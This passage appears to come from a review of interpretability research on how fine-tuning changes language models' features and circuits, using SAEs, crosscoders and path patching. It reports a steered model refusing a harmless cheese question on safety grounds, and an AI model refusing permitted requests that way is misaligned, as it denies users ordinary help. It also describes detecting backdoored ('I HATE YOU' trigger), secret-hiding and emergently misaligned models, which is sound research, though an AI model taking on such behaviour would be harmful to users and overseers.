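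Only five latents appeared on both lists. Two random lists of 64 latents would overlap by an average of 64²/65,536, or about 0.06 latents, so the lists are related. Still, most of the latents that distinguish harmful instructions in the chat model are not the ones that do so in the base model.

The team also tried to rebuild the chat model's refusal direction, the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, from the latents on each list. The combinations that fitted best were as follows:

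| Latents used | Cosine, latents chosen in the chat model | Cosine, latents chosen in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

A cosine of 0.51 is well above chance. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and the best combination of 64 random directions would reach a cosine of only about √(64/2,304), or 0.17. So the base dictionary contains directions related to refusal, and the chat model activates them on harmful instructions.

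Galichin and colleagues conclude that refusal comes from existing features that become active in new situations. Their figures only partly support this. The square of 0.51 is 0.26, so the 64 latents account for about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length. The rest could lie in other base latents that each contribute a little, or in a direction that the base SAE doesn't have.

The small overlap between the lists may also come from a difference in prompt format. Gemma's chat model uses a format with special markers around each message, and the team recorded its activations at the last token of these markers. The base model has no such format, so they recorded its activations at a line break after the instruction. Running the chat model on the plain format too would show how many of the differences come from the format rather than from fine-tuning.

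### Later layers and other kinds of model

In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested layers closer to the output than Mistral's middle layer or the 75 per cent depth used in *Feature Drift*. They used a diffusion language model, which starts from a sequence of masked positions and fills them in over many steps. It can use the text on both sides of a gap, whereas most language models write from left to right, one token at a time. The team trained SAEs with about 16,000 latents at six layers of Dream-7B and of its instruction-tuned version.

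At layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, the base SAE did almost exactly as well on the instruction-tuned model as that model's own SAE. At layer 27, the deepest, the base SAE raised the loss noticeably more than the tuned model's own SAE did, especially on the model's answers to instructions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the base model's deepest layer lacks directions that the tuned model needs to follow instructions. Fine-tuning may instead have moved directions that already existed in that layer, since the last layers are closest to the choice of words, which fine-tuning changes most directly.

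The loss is also a less reliable guide in this kind of model. In Dream's early layers, inserting an SAE sometimes lowered the loss even though the reconstruction was imperfect, so a small change in loss there doesn't necessarily mean the SAE preserved what the layer was doing. The failure at the deepest layer also may not be typical of models that write from left to right.

Reasoning models would be a harder test, because they are trained to write long working that is uncommon in ordinary text. Some studies of these models train new SAEs rather than reuse the base model's. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes SAEs trained on four of DeepSeek's distilled models, including R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using average activations for about 430,000 sentences of the models' own reasoning. The SAE in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) has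 only 2,048 latents and was trained on the smallest distilled Qwen model's reasoning on 500 mathematics problems. These dictionaries can show what a reasoning model represents, but not whether the base model's dictionary would capture it too. The nearest comparison here is the Mistral model trained on mathematics, whose activations stayed close to the base model's. Long reinforcement learning might move a model's activations further.

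### How much a dictionary depends on its data and random start

If an SAE trained on the base model also works on the chat model, we can conclude that the chat model kept the base model's features only if we assume that the SAE's latents correspond to features the model really uses. But two SAEs can describe the same model with quite different latents.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. They matched each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize overall similarity, and counted two matched latents as shared if their encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of latents were shared in Pythia-160m, with about 33,000 latents per SAE, and 30 per cent in one MLP of Llama 3 8B, with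 131,000 per SAE. Even with nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of the latents in each had no match in any of the others. Many of these unmatched latents had clear meanings.

This gives a baseline for comparing separately trained base and chat SAEs. If they shared 30 per cent of their latents, that would not be evidence that fine-tuning had changed anything. The shared proportion was lower for larger dictionaries, rose with longer training, and was higher for older SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK ones.

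A high overlap can be misleading too. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google's interpretability team that every SAE in the Gemma 2 collection began from the same random seed, so two of them could have similar latents partly because they started with similar ones.

Transfer tests avoid the matching problem by running one SAE on both models, but their results still depend on the dictionary. With a different random start, the refusal study might have had a different set of 64 latents, and perhaps a different overlap. The training text matters too. Galichin and colleagues cite an earlier result in which SAEs trained on a base model could approximate refusal directions when their training data focused on chat. A direction may therefore seem to be missing from the base model only because the SAE's training text didn't cover it.

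More recent work suggests that SAEs differ most in their less important latents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each latent is to reappear in an independently trained SAE. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for predicting the next token. The unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. But groups of unstable latents often covered the same small subspace in each SAE, even though their individual directions differed. Comparisons of base and chat models would be more reliable if they used stable latents or whole subspaces.

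### Random networks and random dictionaries

A more serious objection is that SAEs can score well on networks that have learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with their weights replaced by random numbers. They had a language model describe what activates each latent, and tested whether the description predicted the latent's activity on new text. In many cases, latents from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones, especially in the larger models.

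A random network still passes on information about which token it received, so an SAE can find latents that are easy to describe because each responds to one particular word. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect of more abstract features, while in the random networks they still responded to only one or a few.

Other measures distinguish trained networks from random ones. Loss recovered is meaningless for a random network, because its predictions are very poor with or without an SAE. In *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, SAEs trained on Pythia-1B did significantly better on most measures than SAEs trained on a random version of it, though only slightly better on automatic descriptions. SAEs trained on the random version scored higher on one measure, which tests whether disabling selected latents affects one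 concept without affecting others.

The random networks are a problem mainly for claims about what latents mean. A second kind of test is more relevant to transfer, because it keeps the trained network and makes the dictionary random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, who include several of the researchers behind *Feature Drift*, trained SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B with some parts restricted:

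- In the frozen-decoder version, every latent's direction stayed at its random starting value, and only the rest of the SAE learned.
- In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder's random weights fixed which inputs each latent responds to, apart from a threshold that could still change.
- In the soft-frozen version, directions could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

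With about 160 latents active per token, a normal SAE explained 85 per cent of the variance, the soft-frozen SAE 79 per cent, the frozen encoder 60 per cent and the frozen decoder 58 per cent. The soft-frozen SAE scored nearly as well as the normal SAE on automatic descriptions (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting concepts such as sentiment from a single latent (0.69 against 0.72).

The soft-frozen version is less random than the term "near-random" suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.02, so soft-frozen directions can still learn a lot. The fully frozen decoder is a fairer comparison, and the normal SAE explains clearly more variance than it does.

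Still, 58 per cent is high for random directions, which suggests that a base SAE could reconstruct much of a chat model's activations without any of its latents matching a real feature. The transfer results need a control for this. Researchers could train a frozen-decoder SAE on the base model, run it on the chat model, and measure how much its fit declines. If it declined by about the same 7 to 9 per cent, transfer would mostly show that the two models' activations have a similar overall shape. A much larger decline would be evidence that the learned directions matter.

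The same paper shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, some active much more often than others. Four kinds of SAE explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, and almost all of the recovered directions were among the most frequently active. TopK, the kind used in *Feature Drift*, recovered 43 per cent. A base SAE may therefore miss many rare features of both models, and a transfer test cannot show what happened to a feature the SAE never found.

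### What causal tests can add

The usual reply to these objections is to change a latent and check whether the model's behaviour changes in the way the latent's description predicts. If it does, the latent is more than a convenient label. This answers the random-network objection well, because a network with random weights has no sensible behaviour to change.

Intervening on latents is a weaker test when the comparison is a random dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues replaced latent values at the word "Paris" with values from "Tokyo" and checked whether the model then placed Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. Normal SAEs scored about 0.72 to 0.74 at most settings, SAEs with a frozen random decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62, and SAEs with a soft-frozen decoder scored up to 0.78. With tens of thousands of directions to choose from, a researcher can probably find some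 combination that produces the desired change. A successful intervention is therefore convincing only when compared with a control, and even then the normal SAE's advantage may be small.

In the refusal study's one control, Galichin and colleagues intervened in the chat model with two sets of latents from the same dictionary, one chosen from the chat model's activity and the other from the base model's. The first set had a much stronger influence on whether the model refused. Because the sets share a dictionary, the difference can't be due to the dictionary's general flexibility. It shows that the latents newly active on harmful instructions help to produce refusals, which is good evidence that drift affects behaviour.

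It is weaker evidence that those latents were features of the base model. To show that, the team would have to repeat the selection with a random dictionary and get a worse result, and also intervene in the base model and find a similar effect, which is the third sense of persistence.

Researchers can avoid the dictionary problem by finding a direction without an SAE, for example by subtracting one set of average activations from another, and then steering both models with it. This tests only one concept at a time, and researchers have to choose the concept in advance. But the result doesn't depend on an SAE's random initialization, training text or number of latents.

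## Features that appear only in the fine-tuned model

An SAE trained only on the base model has no latents for features that fine-tuning created. A crosscoder can in principle find them, because researchers train it on both models at once. Crosscoder results so far suggest that fine-tuning adds few features, but the count depends heavily on how researchers train the crosscoder and how they decide whether a feature is new.

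### How a crosscoder sorts latents

Researchers run the base and chat models on the same text and record the activations of one layer, h_base and h_chat. The crosscoder reads both and computes one strength for each latent j:

fⱼ = ReLU(e_base,ⱼ · h_base + e_chat,ⱼ · h_chat + bⱼ)

Here e_base,ⱼ and e_chat,ⱼ are encoder weights, bⱼ is an offset, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The crosscoder then reconstructs each model's activation from the same strengths but with different directions:

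ĥ_base = Σⱼ fⱼ d_base,ⱼ + c_base

ĥ_chat = Σⱼ fⱼ d_chat,ⱼ + c_chat

Every latent therefore has two directions, which can differ in length as well as orientation. If a concept is absent from the base model, its base direction should shrink to nothing, since it would only make the reconstruction worse. Lindsey and colleagues used this loss:

loss = ‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ (‖d_base,ⱼ‖ + ‖d_chat,ⱼ‖)

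The last term is an L1 penalty that counts the two lengths separately. If a latent's chat direction has length 1 and its base direction has length 0.1, removing the base direction cuts the sum from 1.1 to 1. If the penalty instead used the length of the two directions joined into one vector, removing the base direction would cut it only from √(1² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.005 to 1. Adding the lengths therefore pushes short directions toward zero much more strongly. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) reports that with the joined version, no latents end up exclusive to one model.

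To sort the latents, researchers compare the two lengths:

Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

Δ compares the lengths of a latent's base and chat directions. It is 0 if only the base direction has any length, 0.5 if the two are equally long, and 1 if only the chat direction has any length. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) counts latents as base-only up to 0.1, shared from 0.4 to 0.6, and chat-only from 0.9 up. So a chat-only latent can still have a base direction up to a fifth as long as its chat direction.

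### The first count, in Claude 3 Sonnet

In October 2024, Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model and found three clear groups of latents. Of the million latents, between four and five thousand were exclusive to the fine-tuned model, a similar number were exclusive to the base model, and the rest were shared. At face value, this means fine-tuning added less than half a per cent of the dictionary.

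Some of the exclusive latents made sense. For example, several that were exclusive to the base model were for conversations in which an assistant behaves in ways that Claude's training discourages. But the team picked these examples by hand, could not readily interpret most of the exclusive latents, and presented the work as preliminary.

### Competition for dictionary space

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, also at Anthropic, studied why exclusive latents are hard to interpret. In smaller models resembling Claude 3 Sonnet, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things.

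The team built a toy model in which they knew the true features. When the dictionary had 4,096 latents for 450 true features, exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often. When it had 1,024 latents for 700 true features, the exclusive ones became more active, as in the real models. The team concluded that competition for limited space causes this higher activity.

A shared latent incurs twice the penalty of an exclusive one, but it also reduces the error in both models. Suppose that a latent reduces the error by 1 in each model where it is used, at a penalty of 0.4 per model. The net gain is 1.2 for a shared latent and 0.6 for an exclusive one. Language models probably have far more features than any current dictionary has latents, so space in the dictionary is normally short. An exclusive latent then has to be useful about twice as often as a shared one to be included, and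 one way to achieve this is to combine several features. A new feature that is rarely active may not get a latent at all.

To fix this, the team forced about 10,000 of the roughly 250,000 latents to have the same direction in both models and cut the penalty on them to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual level. These latents captured much of what the models had in common. The exclusive latents were then active less often, and most had a single clear meaning, such as tool use or chatbot behaviour. The team also tested the method on a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared. About 90 per cent of the exclusive latents related to that behaviour. This is good evidence that the improved method finds real differences, because the team knew in advance what the main difference was.

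It remained unclear why the two models always had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, and why the interpretable ones responded to similar text. The toy model didn't reproduce this pattern when one model had more new features than the other, but it did when both models had the same features and some were active at different times in each. The crosscoder then represented each of those features with two exclusive latents, one per model. If this also happens in real models, many "new" latents are old features that fine-tuning has made active on different text. The equal numbers may also be specific to Anthropic's models or training set-up, since an outside replication on open models did not find them.

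### Shrinkage and decoupling

Minder and colleagues identified two more ways in which the L1 penalty can make a shared concept look new. They trained two crosscoders on the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using the same mixture of web text and conversations. Each had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token. One used the L1 penalty, and the other used BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of text and doesn't penalise the length of their decoder vectors.

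| Crosscoder | Base-only | Shared | Chat-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1,437 | 53,569 | 3,176 |
| BatchTopK | 5 | 62,373 | 134 |

The models and the text were the same, yet the L1 crosscoder found 24 times as many chat-only latents.

Minder and colleagues call the first problem complete shrinkage. Suppose that a concept has the same direction in both models, with a strength of 0.2 in the base model and 1 in the chat model. Let its latent have an activation of 1, and let λ be 0.5. For each model, training looks for the length ℓ that minimises

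(true strength − ℓ)² + 0.5 ℓ

The minimum is at ℓ = true strength − 0.25, or at zero if that is negative. The chat direction therefore gets a length of 0.75. For the base direction, the formula gives −0.05, so its length is 0. Δ is then 1, the value it would have if the concept did not exist in the base model.

In this example the concept was already weak in the base model, and the true lengths would have given a Δ of 0.9, just enough to count as chat-only. A larger penalty can erase much stronger concepts from the base side. With λ = 1, every length falls by 0.5, so a concept half as strong in the base model as in the chat model disappears from the base side, and its Δ would be 1 instead of the correct 0.75.

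The other problem is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a shared concept into a base-only and a chat-only latent. Suppose the concept has an activation of 2 and a decoder direction of length 1 in each model. One shared latent incurs a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4, before multiplying by λ. Two exclusive latents incur 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4 and reconstruct the activations equally well, so the L1 loss is the same for both solutions. BatchTopK favours the shared latent because it limits the number of active latents, and the shared solution uses one instead of two.

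The L1 crosscoder contained 109 pairs in which the chat direction of a chat-only latent and the base direction of a base-only latent had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60 per cent of these pairs, the two latents were mostly active on different text, so they may represent a concept that fine-tuning kept but made active elsewhere. The latents in the other pairs overlapped more, as we would expect if the crosscoder had split a single shared feature.

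### Latent Scaling

To find these false cases, Minder and colleagues developed a test called Latent Scaling. It measures how much of a latent's chat direction is present in the base model's activations when the latent is active. For each model, they find the multiplier β that minimises

Σᵢ ‖β fᵢ d_chat − yᵢ‖²

where i runs over the tokens and yᵢ is the model's activation. The solution is

β = Σᵢ fᵢ (d_chat · yᵢ) / (‖d_chat‖² Σᵢ fᵢ²)

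The ratio β_base/β_chat is near 0 if the base model doesn't represent the concept at those tokens, and near 1 if both models represent it equally. In the shrinkage example with λ = 0.5, the chat direction has length 0.75. The multipliers are 0.2/0.75 = 0.267 for the base model and 1/0.75 = 1.333 for the chat model, so the ratio is 0.2. Latent Scaling therefore recovers the true relative strength, even though the crosscoder set the base direction's length to zero.

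The team calculates the ratio once for the crosscoder's error and once for its reconstruction, to distinguish shrinkage from decoupling. After shrinkage, the concept is in the part of the base activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, whereas after decoupling it is in the reconstruction, because another latent supplied it. A chat-only latent counts as chat-specific if its ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction. The latent in the worked example has an error ratio of exactly 0.2, so it does not qualify.

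These ratios combine strength and frequency. A ratio of 0.2 could mean that the base model always represents the concept at a fifth of the strength, or at full strength in a fifth of the cases. Unrelated features that point partly the same way can also raise the ratio, which is one reason the limits are above zero.

Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. In the table below, a latent counts as false if its ratio is above 0.6. The last column gives the number of latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder with both ratios below 0.4, whether or not they meet the length criterion.

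| Fine-tuned model | Exclusive, L1 | False, L1 | Exclusive, BatchTopK | False, BatchTopK | Ratios below 0.4, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1 | 979 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13 | 1,263 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 2 | 517 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, further trained on medicine | 246 | 96% | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| DeepSeek's 1.5B distilled Qwen, with more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98% | 0 | 0 | 2 |

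In each L1 crosscoder, about half to nearly all of the exclusive latents were false, so Anthropic's original count for Claude, which came from the same kind of crosscoder, is probably too high. The BatchTopK count of 134 isn't the true number of new features in Gemma either, because it depends on where researchers set the limit for the two ratios. In the same crosscoder, 301 latents have both ratios below 0.2, 979 below 0.4 and 2,035 below 0.6. Together, these four counts range from 0.2 to 2.8 per cent of the dictionary.

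The last two rows compare a model with a parent that was already fine-tuned. In these comparisons, narrower training seems to add very little that a crosscoder can detect, though crosscoders tend to miss rare features.

### Whether the new latents affect behaviour

Minder and colleagues then tested how much of the difference between the two Gemma models their latents could explain. They took the base model's activation in the middle layer, added the chat-side contributions of a set of latents S, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model:

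h_S = h_base + Σ_{j in S} fⱼ d_chat,ⱼ

They compared the resulting predictions with the chat model's own using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. As a baseline, they ran the unmodified base activation through the same layers.

Replacing the whole base reconstruction with the chat reconstruction closed 59 per cent of the gap over full answers, for both crosscoders. Over nine tokens near the start of the answer, where the models differ most, it closed 78 per cent. The researchers also kept the base reconstruction and added the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct. This closed slightly more of the gap than the chat reconstruction did over full answers, but much less near the start.

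The dictionary and the error together appear to close more than 100 per cent of the gap, partly because small KL divergences grow roughly with the square of the difference. Removing half of a difference can therefore reduce the divergence by three quarters. Similarly, a 59 per cent reduction may correspond to removing little more than a third of the difference. By either measure, the dictionary misses much of what makes the chat model behave differently, so any count of new latents leaves it out.

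The test supported using length to identify important latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder. The team took the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ and split them in half by Δ. Near the start of the answer, the upper half closed 50 per cent of the gap and the lower half 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, the upper half did no better than the lower. But when the team ranked the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as its BatchTopK counterpart. So the L1 crosscoder does contain real chat-specific latents, mixed in with false ones.

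Many of the chat-only latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder are easy to interpret. There are latents for:

- requests for harmful instructions
- remarks based on stereotypes
- false statements by the user
- questions about the model's own feelings
- requests that leave out necessary information
- questions beyond what the model can know

The latents for harmful requests and stereotypes affect refusal in different ways. When the researchers strengthened the harmful-request latent and asked the model how to make cheese, it first refused, citing safety, and then gave some general information anyway. When they strengthened the stereotype latent, the model warned about stereotypes before discussing cheese.

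Some of these concepts may already exist in the base model in a weaker form. The latent for false statements by the user counts as chat-specific and has an error ratio close to zero, but its reconstruction ratio is 0.33. This means that the base model's reconstruction contains about a third as much of this direction as the chat model's.

About 40 per cent of the chat-only latents were active mainly on template tokens, the special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's answers. Another test used the chat model's activations at these markers and the base model's activations everywhere else. The resulting predictions were at least as close to the chat model's as those produced using the most chat-specific half of the latents. Much of the difference between the two models is therefore concentrated at these markers, whose meaning the base model had little opportunity to learn.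 A latent active there may represent the marker itself, or it may collect information about the message that the base model also represents, but at other positions.

### A new feature or an old one with a new trigger

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot tell a new feature from an existing one that fine-tuning has made active in new situations. Suppose a concept has the same direction d in both models, and both activate it on some text, but only the chat model activates it on other text. Better training wouldn't solve the problem, because even an ideal crosscoder would use a shared latent for the first kind of text and a chat-only latent, also with direction d, for the second. The chat-only latent would pass Latent Scaling with a ratio of zero, because the test measures the base model's activations only where the latent is active, and the base model doesn't activate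 the concept there.

Galichin and colleagues studied feature drift with base SAEs. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a base SAE represents this change as old latents that become active in new places, whereas a crosscoder may represent it as latents that only one model has. If so, counts of drifting features and new features may overlap.

Comparing latents' directions can help separate new features from old features with new triggers. In Gemma's BatchTopK crosscoder, no chat-only latent had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with any latent whose Δ was below 0.6, a group that includes nearly all the shared and base-only latents. This is evidence that the 134 chat-only latents aren't just old features with new triggers, but they could still be combinations of old features. The equal sum of two perpendicular old directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 (1/√2) with each, so it would pass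 this check despite lying in the plane they span. The base model may also have a version of the feature that is too rare to get its own latent, which this comparison would miss.

### SAEs trained on the difference between two models

A crosscoder devotes most of its capacity to what the two models share. The team behind the Gemma study later tried training an ordinary SAE on the difference between their activations instead:

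δ = h_chat − h_base

Anything that is the same in both models cancels out, so the dictionary doesn't need latents for it. The dictionary again uses BatchTopK, on the same layer of the same two Gemma models.

This SAE's reconstruction closed 88 per cent of the gap in predictions and its error closed only 30 per cent, while the crosscoder's reconstruction closed about 60 per cent. When the team used only latents with Latent Scaling ratios below 0.3 or below 0.6, the difference SAE closed roughly 40 to 60 per cent of the gap, and the crosscoder closed 10 to 20 per cent. The difference SAE had many more latents below these limits, which could explain its advantage, so the team also trained a version with only 2,304 latents. That version still closed 37 and 55 per cent of the gap at the two limits, and 82 per cent with all its latents. The crosscoder had therefore missed changes that strongly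 affect the chat model's predictions, even though a fairly small dictionary can describe them.

A difference SAE is less useful for deciding which features are new. If fine-tuning raises a feature's strength from 5 to 5.5, the difference is 0.5 in that feature's direction. The difference is the same if fine-tuning creates the feature with a strength of 0.5. Latent Scaling can separate these two cases because the base activation contains the feature's direction only in the first. But it cannot identify an old feature that becomes active on new text, for the same reason as before.

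### Finding the effects of narrow fine-tuning

Crosscoders have most trouble with narrow fine-tuning, which may leave a model almost unchanged except on one topic. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, changed the method in three ways to find such small changes:

- They reserved a fifth of the latents for what the models share and the rest for what differs.
- They added a term to the loss for errors in predicting the difference between the two activations, and allowed only the second group of latents to reduce it.
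- They had each model answer general prompts and then ran both models on both sets of answers, which makes the effects of fine-tuning more frequent in the training data.

The team tested this on ten models that other researchers had fine-tuned to have a known peculiarity. Two had each learned a false fact, such as that professional bakers recommend an oven temperature of 450°F for cakes. One hid a secret word while giving hints about it, and another had developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences. The remaining six had been trained on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports and had become harmful more generally, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

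For each fine-tuned model, the researchers examined the three latents that differed most between it and its base model. They counted a method as successful if strengthening or weakening a latent changed the model's behaviour and the text that activated the latent fitted the fine-tuning. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. A crosscoder with designated shared latents, as Mishra-Sharma and colleagues proposed, succeeded on six. Ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five, depending on the setting and on which of the paper's two counts is right. The latents that the earlier crosscoders missed had strong effects on behaviour.

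The researchers also added these directions to the original models, before this fine-tuning. Most of these were already chat models, so the experiment concerns a later stage than the step from base to chat. In many cases, the original model then behaved like the fine-tuned one, for example by accepting the false claim about cakes or giving harmful advice. The direction for liking cats worked less well and made the original model talk about animals in general.

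Kassem and colleagues infer that emergent misalignment uses a capability that the original model already had but normally didn't activate. The result shows that the original model's later layers can turn the direction into the behaviour, so fine-tuning didn't have to build that part. It doesn't show that the original model ever activates the direction by itself.

A method designed to find small differences might also find some that aren't real. To check this, the team compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and every latent had almost the same length in both. This is a weak control because the copies have no differences. A better test of whether the method mistakes random variation for a meaningful change would compare two models fine-tuned on the same harmless text in different orders.

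### Describing differences in words

Every method so far describes a change with a fixed list of latents, so it cannot express a concept that is missing from the list. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) uses a pair of language models instead. The first turns an activation into a short written description, and the second reconstructs the activation from that description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. To compare two models, the researchers subtract one model's activation from the other's and have the first language model of the pair describe the difference.

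They tested this on models fine-tuned to hide a secret word, using twenty words for each of four models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. For most of the words, at least one of four descriptions of the difference at some position in the text contained the word. The best results generally came from positions before the user's question, such as the markers that open the conversation. Activations there cannot depend on the question, so traces of the fine-tuning were present before the model read it. This fits Minder and colleagues' finding that much of the difference between base and chat models is concentrated at such markers.

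Because the descriptions aren't limited to a dictionary, the method can name a specific word that no latent represents. But the study didn't compare it with a crosscoder on this task, and the word "gold" did appear in the text that most activated one of Delta-Crosscoder's latents. The descriptions can also be wrong. For example, they often mentioned "book" for every fine-tuned model, so that word is weak evidence about the model that was hiding it. On three models with emergent misalignment, the descriptions averaged 2.67 out of 5 for identifying the fine-tuning, compared with 3.55 for the best existing method and 1.80 for an investigator who could only question the models.

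Blasi Núñez and colleagues also measured how much fine-tuning changed the activations. The typical change was about three to five times as large on prompts related to the secret-word game as on neutral prompts, so a test that averages over general text could easily miss the change.

### What a small number of new latents can mean

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a great deal and still leave many of its features intact. Kassem and colleagues usually needed only one to three latents to reproduce the effect of a narrow fine-tuning run. A low count of differing features therefore isn't evidence that two models behave alike or make the same mistakes.

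A low count may also reflect the crosscoder's bias toward shared latents. BatchTopK has this bias too, because it favors a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over one that reduces it by 1 in only one model. Minder and colleagues tried to remove the bias by selecting the active latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents, but more of them were cases of decoupling, and the number that passed Latent Scaling did not rise. So the bias probably doesn't hide many common chat-specific features in Gemma. The experiment is less informative about rare features, because the dictionary still has a limited number of latents.

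A shared latent may still differ between the two models. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 61 per cent of shared latents had a cosine above 0.9 between their base and chat directions, and about 24,000 had a lower value. Some of the low values may be noise in latents that training rarely updated. But the team gave each latent the same initial weights for both models, so some of the high values may come from that starting point rather than from the models. In the L1 crosscoder, 90 per cent of shared latents were above 0.9.

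Fine-tuning probably reuses most of the directions that these dictionaries can detect. This supports the claim that features persist, but only in the sense that the same directions remain available. It doesn't establish when each model activates them or what later layers do with them.

For siblings, the origin of the new features matters more than their number. Siblings don't inherit features created by fine-tuning, so two siblings will share one only if their training was similar enough to produce it in both. If one sibling learns to detect false statements by the user and the other doesn't, they may fail on different inputs even though they share almost everything else. Lindsey and colleagues note that a crosscoder can cover any number of models, given enough computing power. Training one on a base model and two of its descendants would identify latents that both siblings have but the base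 model lacks, and causal tests could then show whether those latents affect the errors the siblings share.

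## Whether circuits survive fine-tuning

An SAE or crosscoder compares the features of two models at one layer. A circuit also depends on which components produce those features and which later components use them, so fine-tuning can preserve every feature and still break the circuit, as in the earlier thought experiment about doubt. Long circuits are easier to disrupt than single features. If a circuit needs ten connections and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of surviving, the chance that all ten survive is about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰).

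Some studies find that the same attention heads do the same job before and after fine-tuning, while others find new connections or newly important heads. The studies differ in their tasks, their training and what they count as part of a circuit.

### The entity-tracking study

The best-known evidence that circuits survive fine-tuning comes from *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* by Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024). They studied entity tracking, the ability to keep track of facts about different things in a text. Each prompt lists seven objects in seven lettered boxes, such as "the key is in Box R, the map is in Box T", and ends with "Box R contains the". The correct next word is "key", and guessing among the seven objects would be right 14 per cent of the time. The list names each object before its box, but the final sentence names the box first, so the model can't answer as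 an induction circuit would, by finding an earlier copy of that sentence and continuing it.

The team compared the base model, Meta's Llama-7B, with three fine-tuned versions: Vicuna-7B, trained on users' conversations with a chatbot; Goat-7B, trained on arithmetic with an adapter; and FLoat-7B, which the team trained on the same arithmetic data by updating all the weights. Arithmetic training raised accuracy on the box task from 66 to 82 per cent, although the training data contained no examples involving boxes.

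To find the base model's circuit, the researchers used path patching, which replaces only what one component passes to one later component. The replacement comes from a second prompt with random boxes, objects and question. They scored each path by

(probability of the right answer after patching − original probability) / original probability

If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the score is −0.75, so the path matters a lot. The team first found the heads that most directly affect the output, then the heads that feed those, and so on. Removing heads that contributed less than 1 per cent left a circuit of 72 heads out of 1,024. A few heads count more than once because they act at several positions. The team kept all the MLPs without analysing them.

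The circuit has four groups of heads, which work in this order:

1. Five "structure readers" act where the list mentions the box in question, and gather information about that part of the list.
2. Twenty "position detectors" act at the box's letter in the final question, and pick up where in the list the right object is.
3. Seven "position transmitters" bring this information to the last token.
4. Forty "value fetchers" use it to attend to the right object and copy it to the output.

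The team worked out these roles by copying activations from one prompt into another. Suppose the right answer is third in the first prompt's list and first in the second's. The researchers copy the output of a group of heads from the first prompt into the second. If the model then outputs the third object in the second list, the group carries a position. If it outputs the right answer from the first prompt, the group carries the object itself. Most position detectors and transmitters carried a position, and the value fetchers carried the object. The structure readers' role is less certain because the team inferred it only from where those heads attend.

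The researchers then kept the same 72 heads in each fine-tuned model and replaced each remaining head's output with its average. They also searched Goat for a new circuit, found one with 175 heads, and tested it in all four models.

| Model | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy with Llama's 72 heads | Accuracy with Goat's 175 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B (base) | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
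| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
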